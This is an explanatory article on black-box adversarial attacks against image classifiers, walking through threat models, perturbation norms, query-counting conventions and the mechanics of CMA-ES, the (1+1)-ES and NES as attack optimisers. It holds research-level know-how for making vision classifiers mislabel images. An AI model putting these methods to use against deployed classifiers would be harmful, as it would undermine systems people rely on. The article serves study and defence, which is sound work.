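# Black-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers with evolution strategies such as CMA-ES

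## Adversarial examples and what a black-box attacker can see

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "ostrich" or "school bus". An adversarial example is a picture deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. The alteration is often too faint to notice. An attacker who knows the classifier's internal weights can calculate which alterations will work. A black-box attacker doesn't know the weights, and must either submit pictures and learn from the classifier's answers or develop the alterations on another model. Evolution strategies sample candidates, rank them, and sample again near the better ones. They suit an attacker who can submit pictures, because they need only a ranking. CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, is a prominent example.

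### The classifier and its outputs

To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. A grey picture has one number per pixel and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually scale each number to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). A neural network turns this list into one raw score per class, and these raw scores z₁, …, z_K are the logits. A last step, the softmax function, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

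p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The label is the class with the highest probability. Suppose a classifier has only three classes, "cat", "dog" and "fox", and gives a photograph the logits 2, 1 and 0, respectively. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is "cat".

### Two ways to pose the attack

The older formulation looks for the smallest change that works. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x and a wrong label l and looked for a perturbation r, the list of numbers to add to x, that solves

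minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r lying between 0 and 1.

Here f(x + r) is the label of the altered image, and ‖r‖₂ measures the size of r. The last condition ensures that the altered image can be displayed.

The constrained form fixes the permitted size in advance. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, write it as

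maximise L(f(x + τ), y) subject to ‖τ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where τ is the perturbation, y the true label, ε the bound, f now stands for the classifier's scores, and L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on y. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y. If a perturbation pulls the cat logit down from 2 to 1.1, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.45 and the loss rises from 0.41 to 0.81, although the label is still "cat".

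A high loss does not always mean a wrong label. If the true class has probability 0.30 and seven others have 0.10 each, the classifier is still correct, with a loss of 1.20. If the true class has probability 0.45 and a single other class has 0.55, the classifier is wrong, although the loss is only 0.80. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) avoids this mismatch by minimising a margin, the score of the true class minus the highest score among the others, which becomes negative exactly when the label changes.

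In the constrained form, an attack on an image either succeeds or fails, so the attacker can stop at the first success. The result of the minimal-distance form is a distance, which the attacker must keep querying to shrink. Andriushchenko and colleagues left most minimal-distance attacks out of their comparison because those attacks need many more queries.

Both forms rely on the assumption that a small enough change does not alter the true label. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, that this assumption is implicit in the work they reviewed. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

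### Measuring the perturbation

Three measures, all called norms, dominate the literature. L0 counts how many entries changed. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest single change. Take a patch of four grey pixels, each at 0.50, and alter it in three ways:

| Changes to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03, −0.04, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
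| +0.05, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| +0.04, −0.04, +0.04, −0.04 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

An L∞ bound of 0.04 allows the first and third rows but not the second. An L2 bound of 0.05 allows the first two. An L0 bound of 1 allows only the second, and would still allow it if that one pixel were changed to pure white.

The gap between the L∞ and L2 norms of a change grows with the size of the image. In a 224 by 224 colour image, an L∞ bound of 0.05 lets every value change by 0.05, which gives an L2 norm of 19.4. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) caps the L2 norm at 5 in its L2 experiments, or about 0.013 per value if the attacker spreads the change evenly over an image of that size.

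Conventions for measuring perturbations also vary. For L0, Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once however many of its three values change, whereas the software library *Foolbox* (2017) counts each changed value separately. Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 255, where a bound of 8 corresponds to about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues report the root mean square change per value, which for an image with 150,528 values is the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by 388.

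### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen beforehand, such as "ostrich" for a photograph of a bus. The targeted task is harder, and Meunier and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries per image for it, compared with 10,000 for the untargeted one. The difficulty also depends on how the target is chosen. Carlini and Wagner reported results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. Black-box studies commonly choose the target at random, so their targeted success rates usually measure performance on an average target.

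### What the attacker receives

A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute the gradient of the loss in one backward pass. The gradient gives, for every value in the image, how fast the loss changes as that value increases.

A score-based attacker cannot see the model's weights but receives the probabilities or logits for each picture submitted. Each picture, together with its answer, is one query. In the cat example, this attacker sees the probability fall from 0.67 to 0.45 and knows that the perturbation is a change in the right direction. A label-only attacker (also called "decision-based" or "hard-label") receives "cat" both times and learns from the second query only that the picture is still on the same side of the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the label changes.

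Real services often fall between these positions. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) report that Google's Cloud Vision service returned scores for only a handful of top classes, and that these scores did not add up to one, while Google Photos returned labels without scores. Suya and colleagues consider a partial list of scores the most likely case for a deployed classifier, but among their 164 attacks they found only one designed for that case.

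Finally, an attacker may be unable to query the target and have only a surrogate, a substitute model to which they have full access. In a transfer attack, they attack the surrogate and hope that the resulting adversarial examples also fool the target. Suya and colleagues count this as black-box, while Ilyas and colleagues reserve the term for attackers who can query the target. Some attackers combine a surrogate with queries.

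Ilyas and colleagues tested how targeted attacks perform when the attacker sees less of the classifier's output. The attacks had an L∞ bound of 0.05 and targeted Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used in most studies in this field. With all the class scores, the median attack took 11,550 queries and 99.2% succeeded. With only the top class and its probability, the median rose to 49,624 queries and 93.6% succeeded. With only the top label, the median was 2.7 million queries and 90% succeeded, on a smaller sample of 100 images. All three attacks build on the same gradient estimate, so the missing information probably accounts for most of the increase in queries.

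Those figures depend on the attack algorithm as well as on what the attacker can see, and a good algorithm can make up for less informative output. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack, a score-based random search, to an attacker who receives only the top class and its score, and compared it with SignFlip, a label-only attack. With up to 100,000 queries per image, SignFlip did better over most of the range even though it ignored the score.

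### Counting success and queries

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack finds an adversarial example within the query budget, which is the maximum number of queries allowed per image. Careful researchers attack only images that the classifier already labels correctly, because otherwise its ordinary mistakes would count as successes. Carlini and Wagner note that if a network has 80% accuracy, the 20% of images it misclassifies need no perturbation.

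*Back in Black* (2021) argues formally that success rates from two papers are comparable only if the norm, the bound ε and the query budget all match. Changing the bound alone can greatly change the success rate. In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) attacked the network ResNet-50 with the (1+1)-ES, the simplest evolution strategy, which keeps one candidate and replaces it whenever a random variation scores better. The attack's success rate was 22.13% at ε = 0.01 and 95.25% at ε = 0.09. Query budgets also differ between papers. A common choice for untargeted attacks is 10,000 queries, but *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* sets the limit at 2,000, arguing that 10,000 is unrealistic.

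The mean number of queries looks simple and is not, because a failed attack has no natural query count. One convention enters each failure at the full budget. The other leaves failures out. Qiu and colleagues print both, and for untargeted attacks on the network VGG-16, with a budget of 10,000, the two disagree about which algorithm is cheapest. (NES, natural evolution strategies, estimate a gradient from random samples.)

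| Algorithm | Success rate | Mean queries, failures counted as 10,000 | Mean queries, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-ES | 80.24% | 2,006.0 | 37.8 |
| NES | 94.86% | 828.9 | 331.8 |
| CMA-ES | 100% | 155.8 | 155.8 |

With s for the success rate and B for the budget, the two means obey

mean over all images = s × (mean over successes) + (1 − s) × B.

For the (1+1)-ES, the first term is about 30 and the second is 1,976, so nearly all of the 2,006 comes from failures. Its average of 37.8 covers only the images it fooled, which are presumably the easier ones, while the 155.8 for CMA-ES includes images on which the (1+1)-ES used up its budget. Counting failures also has a drawback, because the result then depends on the query budget. If the experimenters had allowed 100,000 queries and the (1+1)-ES had fooled no more images, the 2,006 would have been about 19,800.

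Papers do not always specify which mean they report, but sometimes it can be worked out from the other figures. Meunier and colleagues report a mean of 466 queries for one version of the (1+1)-ES, with 95.2% success and a budget of 10,000. Failures counted at the full budget would alone add 480 to the mean, so the 466 must exclude them. Their most successful CMA-ES version has a mean of 630 at 99.2% success. If both means follow the same convention, counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises them to about 924 for the (1+1)-ES and 705 for CMA-ES, which reverses the order here as well.

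The median, the query count that half the attacks stay within, is less sensitive to a few images that need many queries, but it can also hide them. On VGG-16, all three algorithms in the table have a median of 3 queries, which Qiu and colleagues take as a sign that random noise alone fools the network on many images at that bound. An attack that fails on a fifth of the images can have the same median of 3 as one that never fails. When fewer than half the attacks succeed, a median that includes failures equals the query budget, which is 10,000 for the (1+1)-ES at ε = 0.01.

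Three papers use better remedies than picking one number. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, add a mean over only the images on which the weakest baseline also succeeded, so that the attacks are compared on the same images. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* plots the success rate against the number of queries and reports the area under the curve. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports its query statistics both ways.

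### The size of the search and the first evolved images

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the attacker may change every one of them. An attacker without access to the model's weights could estimate the gradient by slightly raising and lowering each value, but this takes 301,056 queries for a single step. Moon and colleagues estimated that an early attack of this kind needed about half a million queries per step on moderately sized images. Restricting each change to +ε or −ε still leaves 2 to the power of 150,528 candidates.

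The first adversarial examples against deep networks came from attackers with access to the gradient. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that they could produce one for every sample they tried on the networks they studied, and that many of these also fooled networks trained with different settings or on different data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to the networks' largely linear behaviour, which lets many tiny changes add up, and derived a fast one-step attack from this explanation. In the same month, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (published at a conference in 2015) that an evolutionary algorithm could fool a network using only its output scores. The resulting "fooling images" look like static or abstract patterns, but the network assigns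 them to a familiar class with near certainty. They don't meet the definition of adversarial examples given above, because they have no original image to stay near, no true label to preserve and no perturbation norm to bound.

Nguyen and colleagues kept an archive of the best image found so far for each class. At each step their algorithm picked an image from the archive, mutated it at random, and ran it through the network. If the mutated image scored higher for any class than the archived image for that class, it replaced that image. On a small network for handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced unrecognisable images that the network classed as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

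ImageNet was much harder when evolution worked on raw pixels. Each image had 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values, all starting as noise, and after 20,000 generations the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99% or more. Median confidence rose to 88.11% after only 5,000 generations when evolution worked instead on small pattern-producing networks, which take a pixel's position and return its colour, so that one mutation can alter a whole stripe or a symmetry.

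Adding fooling images to the training data as a separate class made the ImageNet network harder to fool, and its median confidence in newly evolved images fell to 11.7%. The digit networks were as easy to fool after 15 rounds of this retraining as before. Some fooling images also transferred between networks. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet the same label that GoogLeNet did.

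The gap between 21.59% and 88.11% is early evidence that the choice of what to evolve can matter more than how long evolution runs. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of variables, because the pattern-producing networks also tend to produce regular shapes, and some of the resulting images share colours or textures with their target class.

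## How CMA-ES and simpler evolution strategies search

An evolution strategy searches for a list of numbers x that minimizes a function f(x), using only evaluations of f. In an image attack, x describes the perturbation, f(x) is the fitness (for example, the margin by which the true class leads), and each evaluation uses one query. The strategy samples candidates around a current guess m and uses their fitness to decide where to sample next.

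A function of two variables is enough to show how the algorithms differ:

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂ − 4)² + 10(x₁ − x₂)²

Its minimum is 0, at (2, 2), which lies in a valley along the diagonal x₁ = x₂. The function curves ten times as sharply across the valley as along it. Every example below starts at (0, 0), where f is 16.

### The (1+1)-ES

The (1+1)-ES keeps one point m and one step size σ. At each step it draws a vector z of independent standard normal numbers and evaluates

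x = m + σz.

If f(x) ≤ f(m), then x replaces m and σ is multiplied by a factor a > 1. Otherwise m stays and σ is multiplied by a^(−1/4). For example, with m = (0, 0), σ = 1 and a = 1.5, a first draw of (1, 0.5) gives the candidate (1, 0.5). Its fitness is 8.75, so it replaces m, and σ rises to 1.5. If the next draw is (0.5, −1), the candidate is (1.75, −1), high on the valley wall with a fitness of 86.2. The algorithm rejects it and cuts σ to 1.36.

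With these factors, one success cancels four failures, so σ holds steady when a fifth of the candidates succeed. This is the one-fifth rule, which *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* (2021) credits to Ingo Rechenberg, one of the founders of evolution strategies. On a smooth slope, very short steps succeed about half the time but gain little, while very long steps almost never succeed. The best success rate lies in between and depends on the function. According to *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013), one fifth is a compromise between the best rates for two test functions, a round bowl and a corridor.

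Some versions draw each entry of z from a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. A standard Cauchy sample exceeds 10 in absolute value about 6% of the time, while this practically never happens with a standard Gaussian. As a result, most variables change a little and a few change a lot. Meunier and colleagues found that Cauchy sampling worked better than Gaussian sampling in their attacks, and argue that it helps when some variables need large steps and others small ones.

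The (1+1)-ES uses one step size σ for all directions. In a narrow valley, σ must shrink until steps fit across the valley, which also slows progress along it.

### NES and the estimated gradient

Natural evolution strategies put the question differently. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, define the expected fitness of a search distribution π with parameters θ,

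J(θ) = E[f(x)], with x drawn from π(x | θ),

and improve θ by following the gradient of J. The attacker cannot differentiate f, but can differentiate π, whose formula is known. Because the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

∇J(θ) = E[f(x) ∇ log π(x | θ)],

and averaging the bracket over sampled points gives an estimate. This is the score-function estimate. ("Score" here means ∇ log π and has nothing to do with the classifier's scores.) For a Gaussian with mean m and a fixed width σ, ∇ log π with respect to m is (x − m)/σ², so with x = m + σz the estimate from λ samples is

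g = (1/λσ) Σ f(m + σz_k) z_k.

To minimise f, the algorithm then moves m a small distance against g.

The formula is correct on average but very noisy. At the start of the example, the true gradient of f is (−8, −8). With σ = 0.1, the draw z = (1, 0.5) has fitness 14.85 and gives the estimate (148.5, 74.2), which has the wrong sign and is far too large. Most of the estimate comes from the constant 16 in the fitness, which does not depend on direction and whose effect would cancel only over a great many samples.

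Sampling in pairs removes the constant. For every z the algorithm also evaluates −z, and k pairs give

g = (1/2kσ) Σ [f(m + σz_k) − f(m − σz_k)] z_k.

For z = (1, 0.5), the two fitness values are 14.85 and 17.25, so the pair contributes (−12, −6). A second pair with z = (−0.5, 1) contributes (2, −4). Their average is (−5, −5), which points in the same direction as the true gradient.

Each difference divided by 2σ is a central finite difference, which measures how fast f changes along z. The classical method does this along each coordinate axis, which takes 2n evaluations for n variables. NES does it along random directions and can stop after any number of pairs. The two directions in the example happened to be perpendicular and equally long, so they worked like a rotated set of axes.

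Using fewer pairs gives a less accurate direction. If f is close to linear over the sampled distance, an estimate from k pairs is typically √(1 + (n + 1)/k) times as long as the true gradient, and nearly all the extra length is random error perpendicular to the gradient. With 25 pairs and n = 150,528, the number of values in a 224 by 224 colour image, the factor is about 78. The estimate still points slightly downhill, and the perpendicular errors partly cancel over many steps. Ilyas and colleagues' NES attack on classifiers uses paired estimates of this kind.

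NES can adapt σ as well as m, but it does this badly with the plain gradient. Wierstra and colleagues show that the gradient's updates grow like 1/σ, so as the distribution narrows around a minimum, the steps become larger and move the search away again. In 1,000 runs on the one-variable function z², with a small learning rate, the plain gradient typically failed to settle on the minimum.

The natural gradient corrects this by measuring a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than the parameters. Moving the mean by 0.1 changes the distribution greatly if σ is 0.01 but hardly at all if σ is 10. The correction multiplies the plain gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to each parameter. For the mean of a Gaussian of width σ, this means multiplying by σ², so the term (x − m)/σ² becomes x − m and the steps shrink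 along with the distribution.

### One generation of CMA-ES

CMA-ES learns both the width and the shape of its search distribution. It samples from the Gaussian N(m, σ²C), where C is a symmetric n × n covariance matrix. The diagonal entries of C set how much each variable varies, and the off-diagonal entries set how strongly two variables vary together. If C is the identity matrix, the samples form a round cloud. Other choices of C can stretch the cloud into an ellipsoid pointing in any direction.

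Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out the algorithm with its default settings. A generation starts by sampling λ candidates,

x_k = m + σy_k, with y_k drawn from N(0, C) and λ = 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The default λ is 6 for two variables and still only 39 for 150,528. In the example let σ = 1 and C = I, the identity, and suppose the six candidates come out as below.

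| Rank | Candidate | Fitness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 1.0) | 4.00 | 0.637 |
| 2 | (1.0, 0.5) | 8.75 | 0.285 |
| 3 | (0.0, 0.5) | 14.75 | 0.078 |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0.0) | 22.75 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.5, −1.0) | 42.75 | 0 |
| 6 | (−1.5, −0.5) | 46.00 | 0 |

The weights depend only on rank. The candidate of rank i in the better half gets a weight proportional to ln((λ + 1)/2) − ln i, and the algorithm rescales these weights to sum to 1. The mean then moves to the weighted average of the better half:

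m ← m + σ⟨y⟩, with ⟨y⟩ = Σ w_i y_i.

Here y_i is the step to the candidate of rank i. The new mean is (0.92, 0.82), where f is 5.2. Averaging also reduces random error, and μ_eff = 1/Σ w_i² measures how much. In this example μ_eff is 2.03, so the three unequal weights reduce the error about as much as two equal weights would.

Next, CMA-ES adjusts the step size. Counting successes, as the (1+1)-ES does, would ignore most of the information in the population, so CMA-ES keeps a running record of recent moves of the mean, called an evolution path:

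p_σ ← (1 − c_σ)p_σ + √(c_σ(2 − c_σ)μ_eff) C^(−1/2)⟨y⟩

σ ← σ exp[(c_σ/d_σ)(‖p_σ‖/E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1)]

The factor C^(−1/2) undoes the stretching by C, so the path's expected length does not depend on its direction. E‖N(0, I)‖ is the path's average length if the ranking were random, and is close to √n. Suppose the mean makes three moves of length 1. If they all point the same way, their sum has length 3, and fewer, longer steps would have covered the same distance. If each move reverses the one before, the sum has length 1, and the steps are too long. If the moves are perpendicular, the sum has length 1.73, which is about what random ranking would give, so σ stays the same.

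In the example, the path starts at zero. After one generation its length is 1.46, more than the expected 1.25, so σ rises from 1 to 1.05.

A separate path, without the factor C^(−1/2), feeds the update of the covariance matrix:

p_c ← (1 − c_c)p_c + √(c_c(2 − c_c)μ_eff) ⟨y⟩

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ)C + c₁ p_c p_cᵀ + c_μ Σ w_i y_i y_iᵀ

The matrix p pᵀ has the entry p_i p_j in row i and column j. Adding it to C stretches the cloud only along p. The c₁ term, called the rank-one update, adds one such matrix. The c_μ term, called the rank-μ update, adds one for each of the μ selected candidates. Both updates make steps like the recent successful ones more likely, while the formula's first term slowly fades out old information.

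With the default settings p_c becomes (1.22, 1.08). The two products, with the weights applied, are

p_c p_cᵀ = [1.48, 1.31; 1.31, 1.17]

Σ w_i y_i y_iᵀ = [0.92, 0.78; 0.78, 0.73]

and with c₁ = 0.155 and c_μ = 0.058 the new covariance matrix is

C = [1.07, 0.25; 0.25, 1.01],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The round cloud has become an ellipse about 28% longer than it is wide. Its long axis lies at 42 degrees to the x₁ axis, while the valley lies at 45 degrees. The best shape for this function is about 3.2 times as long as it is wide, so one generation has found nearly the right direction and only a small part of the stretch.

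The example leaves out two details of the current default algorithm. Since 2016, the update of C has given negative weights to the worse half of the population, which narrows the cloud in directions that led to bad candidates. The short source code printed in Hansen's tutorial also omits these weights. The second detail is that the algorithm pauses the update of p_c when p_σ is unusually long.

### Why the covariance update has this form

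The rank-μ term measures the selected steps from the old mean. In the example, the selected candidates have a weighted variance of 1.60 along the diagonal when measured from the old mean (0, 0), compared with 1 for the original cloud. Their variance is only 0.09 when measured from their own average. An algorithm that refits the Gaussian around the new mean would therefore shrink its distribution along the direction it should be moving. Hansen identifies this as a cause of premature convergence in EMNA, a related algorithm.

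The matrix y yᵀ is the same for y and −y, so the rank-μ term doesn't record whether successive steps went the same way or back and forth. The path p_c does, because steps in opposite directions cancel in it and repeated steps build up. Hansen reports that on functions with one long axis, using the path reduces the number of evaluations needed to learn a nearly optimal C to order n, even though c₁ is only about 2/n². The rank-one term, which is built from p_c, matters most in small populations, where each generation provides little information for estimating C.

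The default rates depend only on n and μ_eff:

| Setting | Default | n = 2 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population λ | 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋ | 6 | 24 |
| Path for σ, c_σ | (μ_eff + 2)/(n + μ_eff + 5) | 0.446 | 0.0089 |
| Damping d_σ | 1 + 2 max(0, √((μ_eff − 1)/(n + 1)) − 1) + c_σ | 1.446 | 1.009 |
| Path for C, c_c | (4 + μ_eff/n)/(n + 4 + 2μ_eff/n) | 0.625 | 0.0040 |
| Rank-one rate c₁ | 2/((n + 1.3)² + μ_eff) | 0.155 | 0.0000020 |
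| Rank-μ rate c_μ | 2(μ_eff − 2 + 1/μ_eff)/((n + 2)² + μ_eff), at most 1 − c₁ | 0.058 | 0.0000103 |

The inverse of a rate is roughly the number of past generations that influence the current value. With 1,000 variables, this is about 110 generations for the σ path and about 81,000 for the matrix C, with its two rates added together. The step size can therefore change quickly while the shape changes slowly, which is one of Hansen's reasons for controlling σ separately. The shape has to change slowly because C has about n²/2 separate entries, too many to estimate from a handful of candidates per generation. Hansen warns that too high a rate makes the matrix degenerate. Whether C can be learned within an attack's budget therefore depends heavily on n.

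If f is a bowl with elliptical contours, the ideal C is proportional to the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f. A search with this C behaves as if the bowl were round. Newton-type methods also use the inverse Hessian, but CMA-ES approaches it without derivatives. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy without a matrix* (2026) tracked the eigenvalues of C, the squared lengths of the ellipsoid's axes, as the standard algorithm adapted C in a run with 30 variables.

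Hansen notes that strong empirical evidence and good intuition support the choice of the inverse Hessian, but a rigorous proof is missing. *A Superlinearly Convergent Evolution Strategy* (2025) describes the (1+4)-HE-ES, a relative of CMA-ES, as the first evolution strategy with a thorough proof that adapting the covariance helps. For CMA-ES itself, *Irreducibility of nonsmooth state-space models with an application to CMA-ES* (2024) establishes properties that a convergence proof would need. None of these results concerns a neural network's loss, which is not an elliptical bowl.

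### What ranking buys and what it discards

Both the (1+1)-ES and CMA-ES use fitness values only to rank candidates. Replacing f with any order-preserving function of f, such as f³ or exp(f), therefore leaves every later candidate the same, given the same random draws. An attacker who minimises the probability p of the true class gets the same search as one who minimises log p. The choice does affect the NES estimate above, because a fall in p from 0.002 to 0.001 is a hundred times smaller than a fall from 0.9 to 0.8, but about six times larger in log p. Wierstra and colleagues address this with "fitness shaping", which replaces the raw values with numbers based on rank.

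Ranking also limits the damage from outliers. If the worst candidate's fitness in the example had been 46 million, the generation would have produced the same result.

The attacker still has to rank candidates by the right quantity. Cross-entropy can rank a correctly labelled image ahead of a misclassified one, which the margin never does. Rank invariance does not apply to a switch between the two measures, because they can order the same candidates differently.

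Ranking candidates discards the size of an improvement. A candidate that beats its neighbour by 0.000001 gets the same extra weight as one that beats it by 10, and if the classifier's outputs are noisy, the smaller difference may be due to chance. From each query, the (1+1)-ES gets at most one bit of information, whether the new candidate is better. A full ranking of 39 candidates holds at most log₂(39!), or about 154 bits, which is roughly four per query. A probability reported to several decimal places holds more, but much of its information may not help choose where to search next.

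Ranking gives no information when all the candidates tie. Hansen designed the updates so that a random order leaves m, C and the logarithm of σ unchanged on average, so the search moves at random when the fitness is flat. He advises stopping and reformulating the objective in that case. An attacker who sees only labels meets this problem immediately, because all candidates on the same side of the decision boundary get the same label.

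### CMA-ES as a natural-gradient method

CMA-ES grew out of practical rules for successful steps, and NES out of a formula for a gradient. The two turn out to be closely related. Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, a paper whose journal version appeared in 2017, start from a general recipe: replace each fitness value with a weight based on its rank, and follow the natural gradient of the expected weight. For Gaussians described by their mean and covariance matrix, they prove that the recipe yields

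m ← m + η Σ w_i(x_i − m)

C ← C + η Σ w_i[(x_i − m)(x_i − m)ᵀ − C],

where η is a learning rate and C stands for the whole covariance, including σ². These are the mean update and the rank-μ update of CMA-ES. The reason is easy to see for the mean. The derivative of log π with respect to m is C⁻¹(x − m), the inverse Fisher matrix for the mean is C, and the product is x − m. Ollivier and colleagues credit the core of the result to two groups who published it in 2010.

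Only part of CMA-ES matches a natural-gradient method. The match requires the same learning rate for the mean m and the covariance matrix C, whereas CMA-ES normally updates the mean at full rate and the matrix much more slowly. It also leaves out the rank-one update and the control of σ by path length, and therefore both evolution paths, which give the full algorithm a memory of earlier steps.

The NES used in attacks on classifiers is a much simpler member of the same family. It samples from a round Gaussian of fixed width σ and learns only the mean, so the natural gradient is the plain gradient multiplied by σ². In practice, CMA-ES differs by also adapting the distribution's shape and width, and by using the samples' ranks instead of their raw objective values.

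### The cost of the matrix and separable CMA-ES

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the full matrix C has n² ≈ 2.27 × 10¹⁰ entries, which take up about 91 GB in single precision (four bytes each). Storing only one of each symmetric pair would halve this, but the standard algorithm also needs the eigenvectors of C, which fill another matrix of the full size. Sampling a candidate requires multiplying a vector by a matrix of this size, which takes about 23 billion multiplications before the classifier is queried. *LM-CMA* (2015) called efficient storage of the matrix impossible on non-trivial problems with more than 10,000 variables.

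Ros and Hansen (2008), in *A Simple Modification in CMA-ES Achieving Linear Time and Space Complexity*, keep only the diagonal of C. Their separable CMA-ES stores n variances, about 0.6 MB for the same image, and draws each variable independently. Memory and computing time per candidate grow in proportion to n. With far fewer numbers to learn, the algorithm can also learn faster, so Ros and Hansen raise the learning rate for C by a factor of (n + 2)/3, or about 50,000 for 150,528 variables. Duwe, Münz and Hoos, in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, cite the size of the full matrix as their reason for using the diagonal form on images.

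A diagonal matrix can make the cloud wide in one variable and narrow in another, but the axes of the ellipsoid always stay parallel to the coordinate axes. In the worked example, separable CMA-ES would keep the two diagonal entries, both close to 1, and drop the off-diagonal 0.25. The cloud would remain almost round, and further learning could not align it with the valley, because only the off-diagonal entry can represent that x₁ and x₂ should rise together. In an image, a diagonal matrix cannot represent that two neighbouring pixels should brighten together, or that one should brighten as the other darkens. The mean can still move diagonally, but the search has to find each combined move afresh by chance.

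Hansen, Müller and Koumoutsakos (2003) point out that full CMA-ES behaves the same under any linear change of coordinates, apart from where it starts. The separable form loses this property, and Ros and Hansen ran both algorithms on original and rotated test functions to measure the effect. On functions whose variables do not interact, the separable form needed about a tenth as many evaluations as full CMA-ES with 100 variables. On a fully rotated elliptical bowl whose curvatures differed by a factor of a million, the separable form reached the target only with two variables.

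The results are less one-sided on the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley in which each variable interacts with its neighbours. With few variables, the separable form was about 50 times slower than full CMA-ES, but above 100 variables it needed fewer evaluations, apparently because full CMA-ES was so slow to learn its matrix. Rotating the function removed this advantage, and full CMA-ES was at least ten times better in every dimension tested, up to 100. The outcome therefore depends on the number of variables, how strongly they interact, and whether the coordinates, which the attacker chooses in an attack, suit the problem.

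## Turning an image attack into a search problem

To attack an image with an evolution strategy, the attacker must choose a fitness function to rank the candidates and a way to convert a list of unconstrained real numbers into a perturbation. Both choices affect what the search can find within its query budget.

### Choosing the fitness

Qiu and colleagues maximise the cross-entropy, −log p_y, for untargeted attacks and log p_t for targeted attacks, where y is the true class and t is the target class. Meunier and colleagues use the same two functions, and for untargeted attacks they also test the margin between the true class and its closest rival, computed from probabilities.

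These functions can disagree about which candidate is best. Suppose the image shows a cat, the target class is "fox", and the classifier gives three candidates the probabilities below. No single class grouped under "all others" exceeds 0.10.

| Candidate | Cat | Dog | Fox | All others | Cross-entropy for "cat" | Margin of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
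| B | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Cross-entropy ranks A first because "cat" has lost the most probability there, even though no other class has gained much. The margin ranks B first because the probability of "dog" is almost as high as that of "cat". The target-class probability ranks C first. CMA-ES gives the top candidate the largest weight, so the mean would move in a different direction in each case.

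An attacker who sees logits can also use the logit margin z_y − z_j, which equals log(p_y/p_j). It always has the same sign as the probability margin but can rank candidates differently. For example, a lead of 0.50 over 0.40 is larger than a lead of 0.20 over 0.12 in probability (0.10 against 0.08) but smaller in logits (0.22 against 0.51).

Meunier and colleagues tested eight untargeted attack configurations on Inception-v3, each with cross-entropy and with the probability margin as the loss, and the margin gave a higher success rate every time. The (1+1)-ES gained the most from the margin. In one configuration, its failures fell from 2.7% to 1.2%, and its successful attacks took an average of 347 queries instead of 510. For the most successful version of CMA-ES, failures fell only from 0.8% to 0.6%. Meunier and colleagues call the two losses comparable, which is fair for CMA-ES but understates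 the margin's advantage for the (1+1)-ES.

The target-class probability can also misrank candidates. If the target is "fox", a candidate with 0.30 on "fox" and 0.60 on "cat" ranks above one with 0.20 on "fox" and 0.10 on each of eight other classes, although the classifier labels only the second "fox". Qiu and colleagues stop as soon as a query succeeds, so misranking can steer their search away from a successful image but can't make them discard one they have already found.

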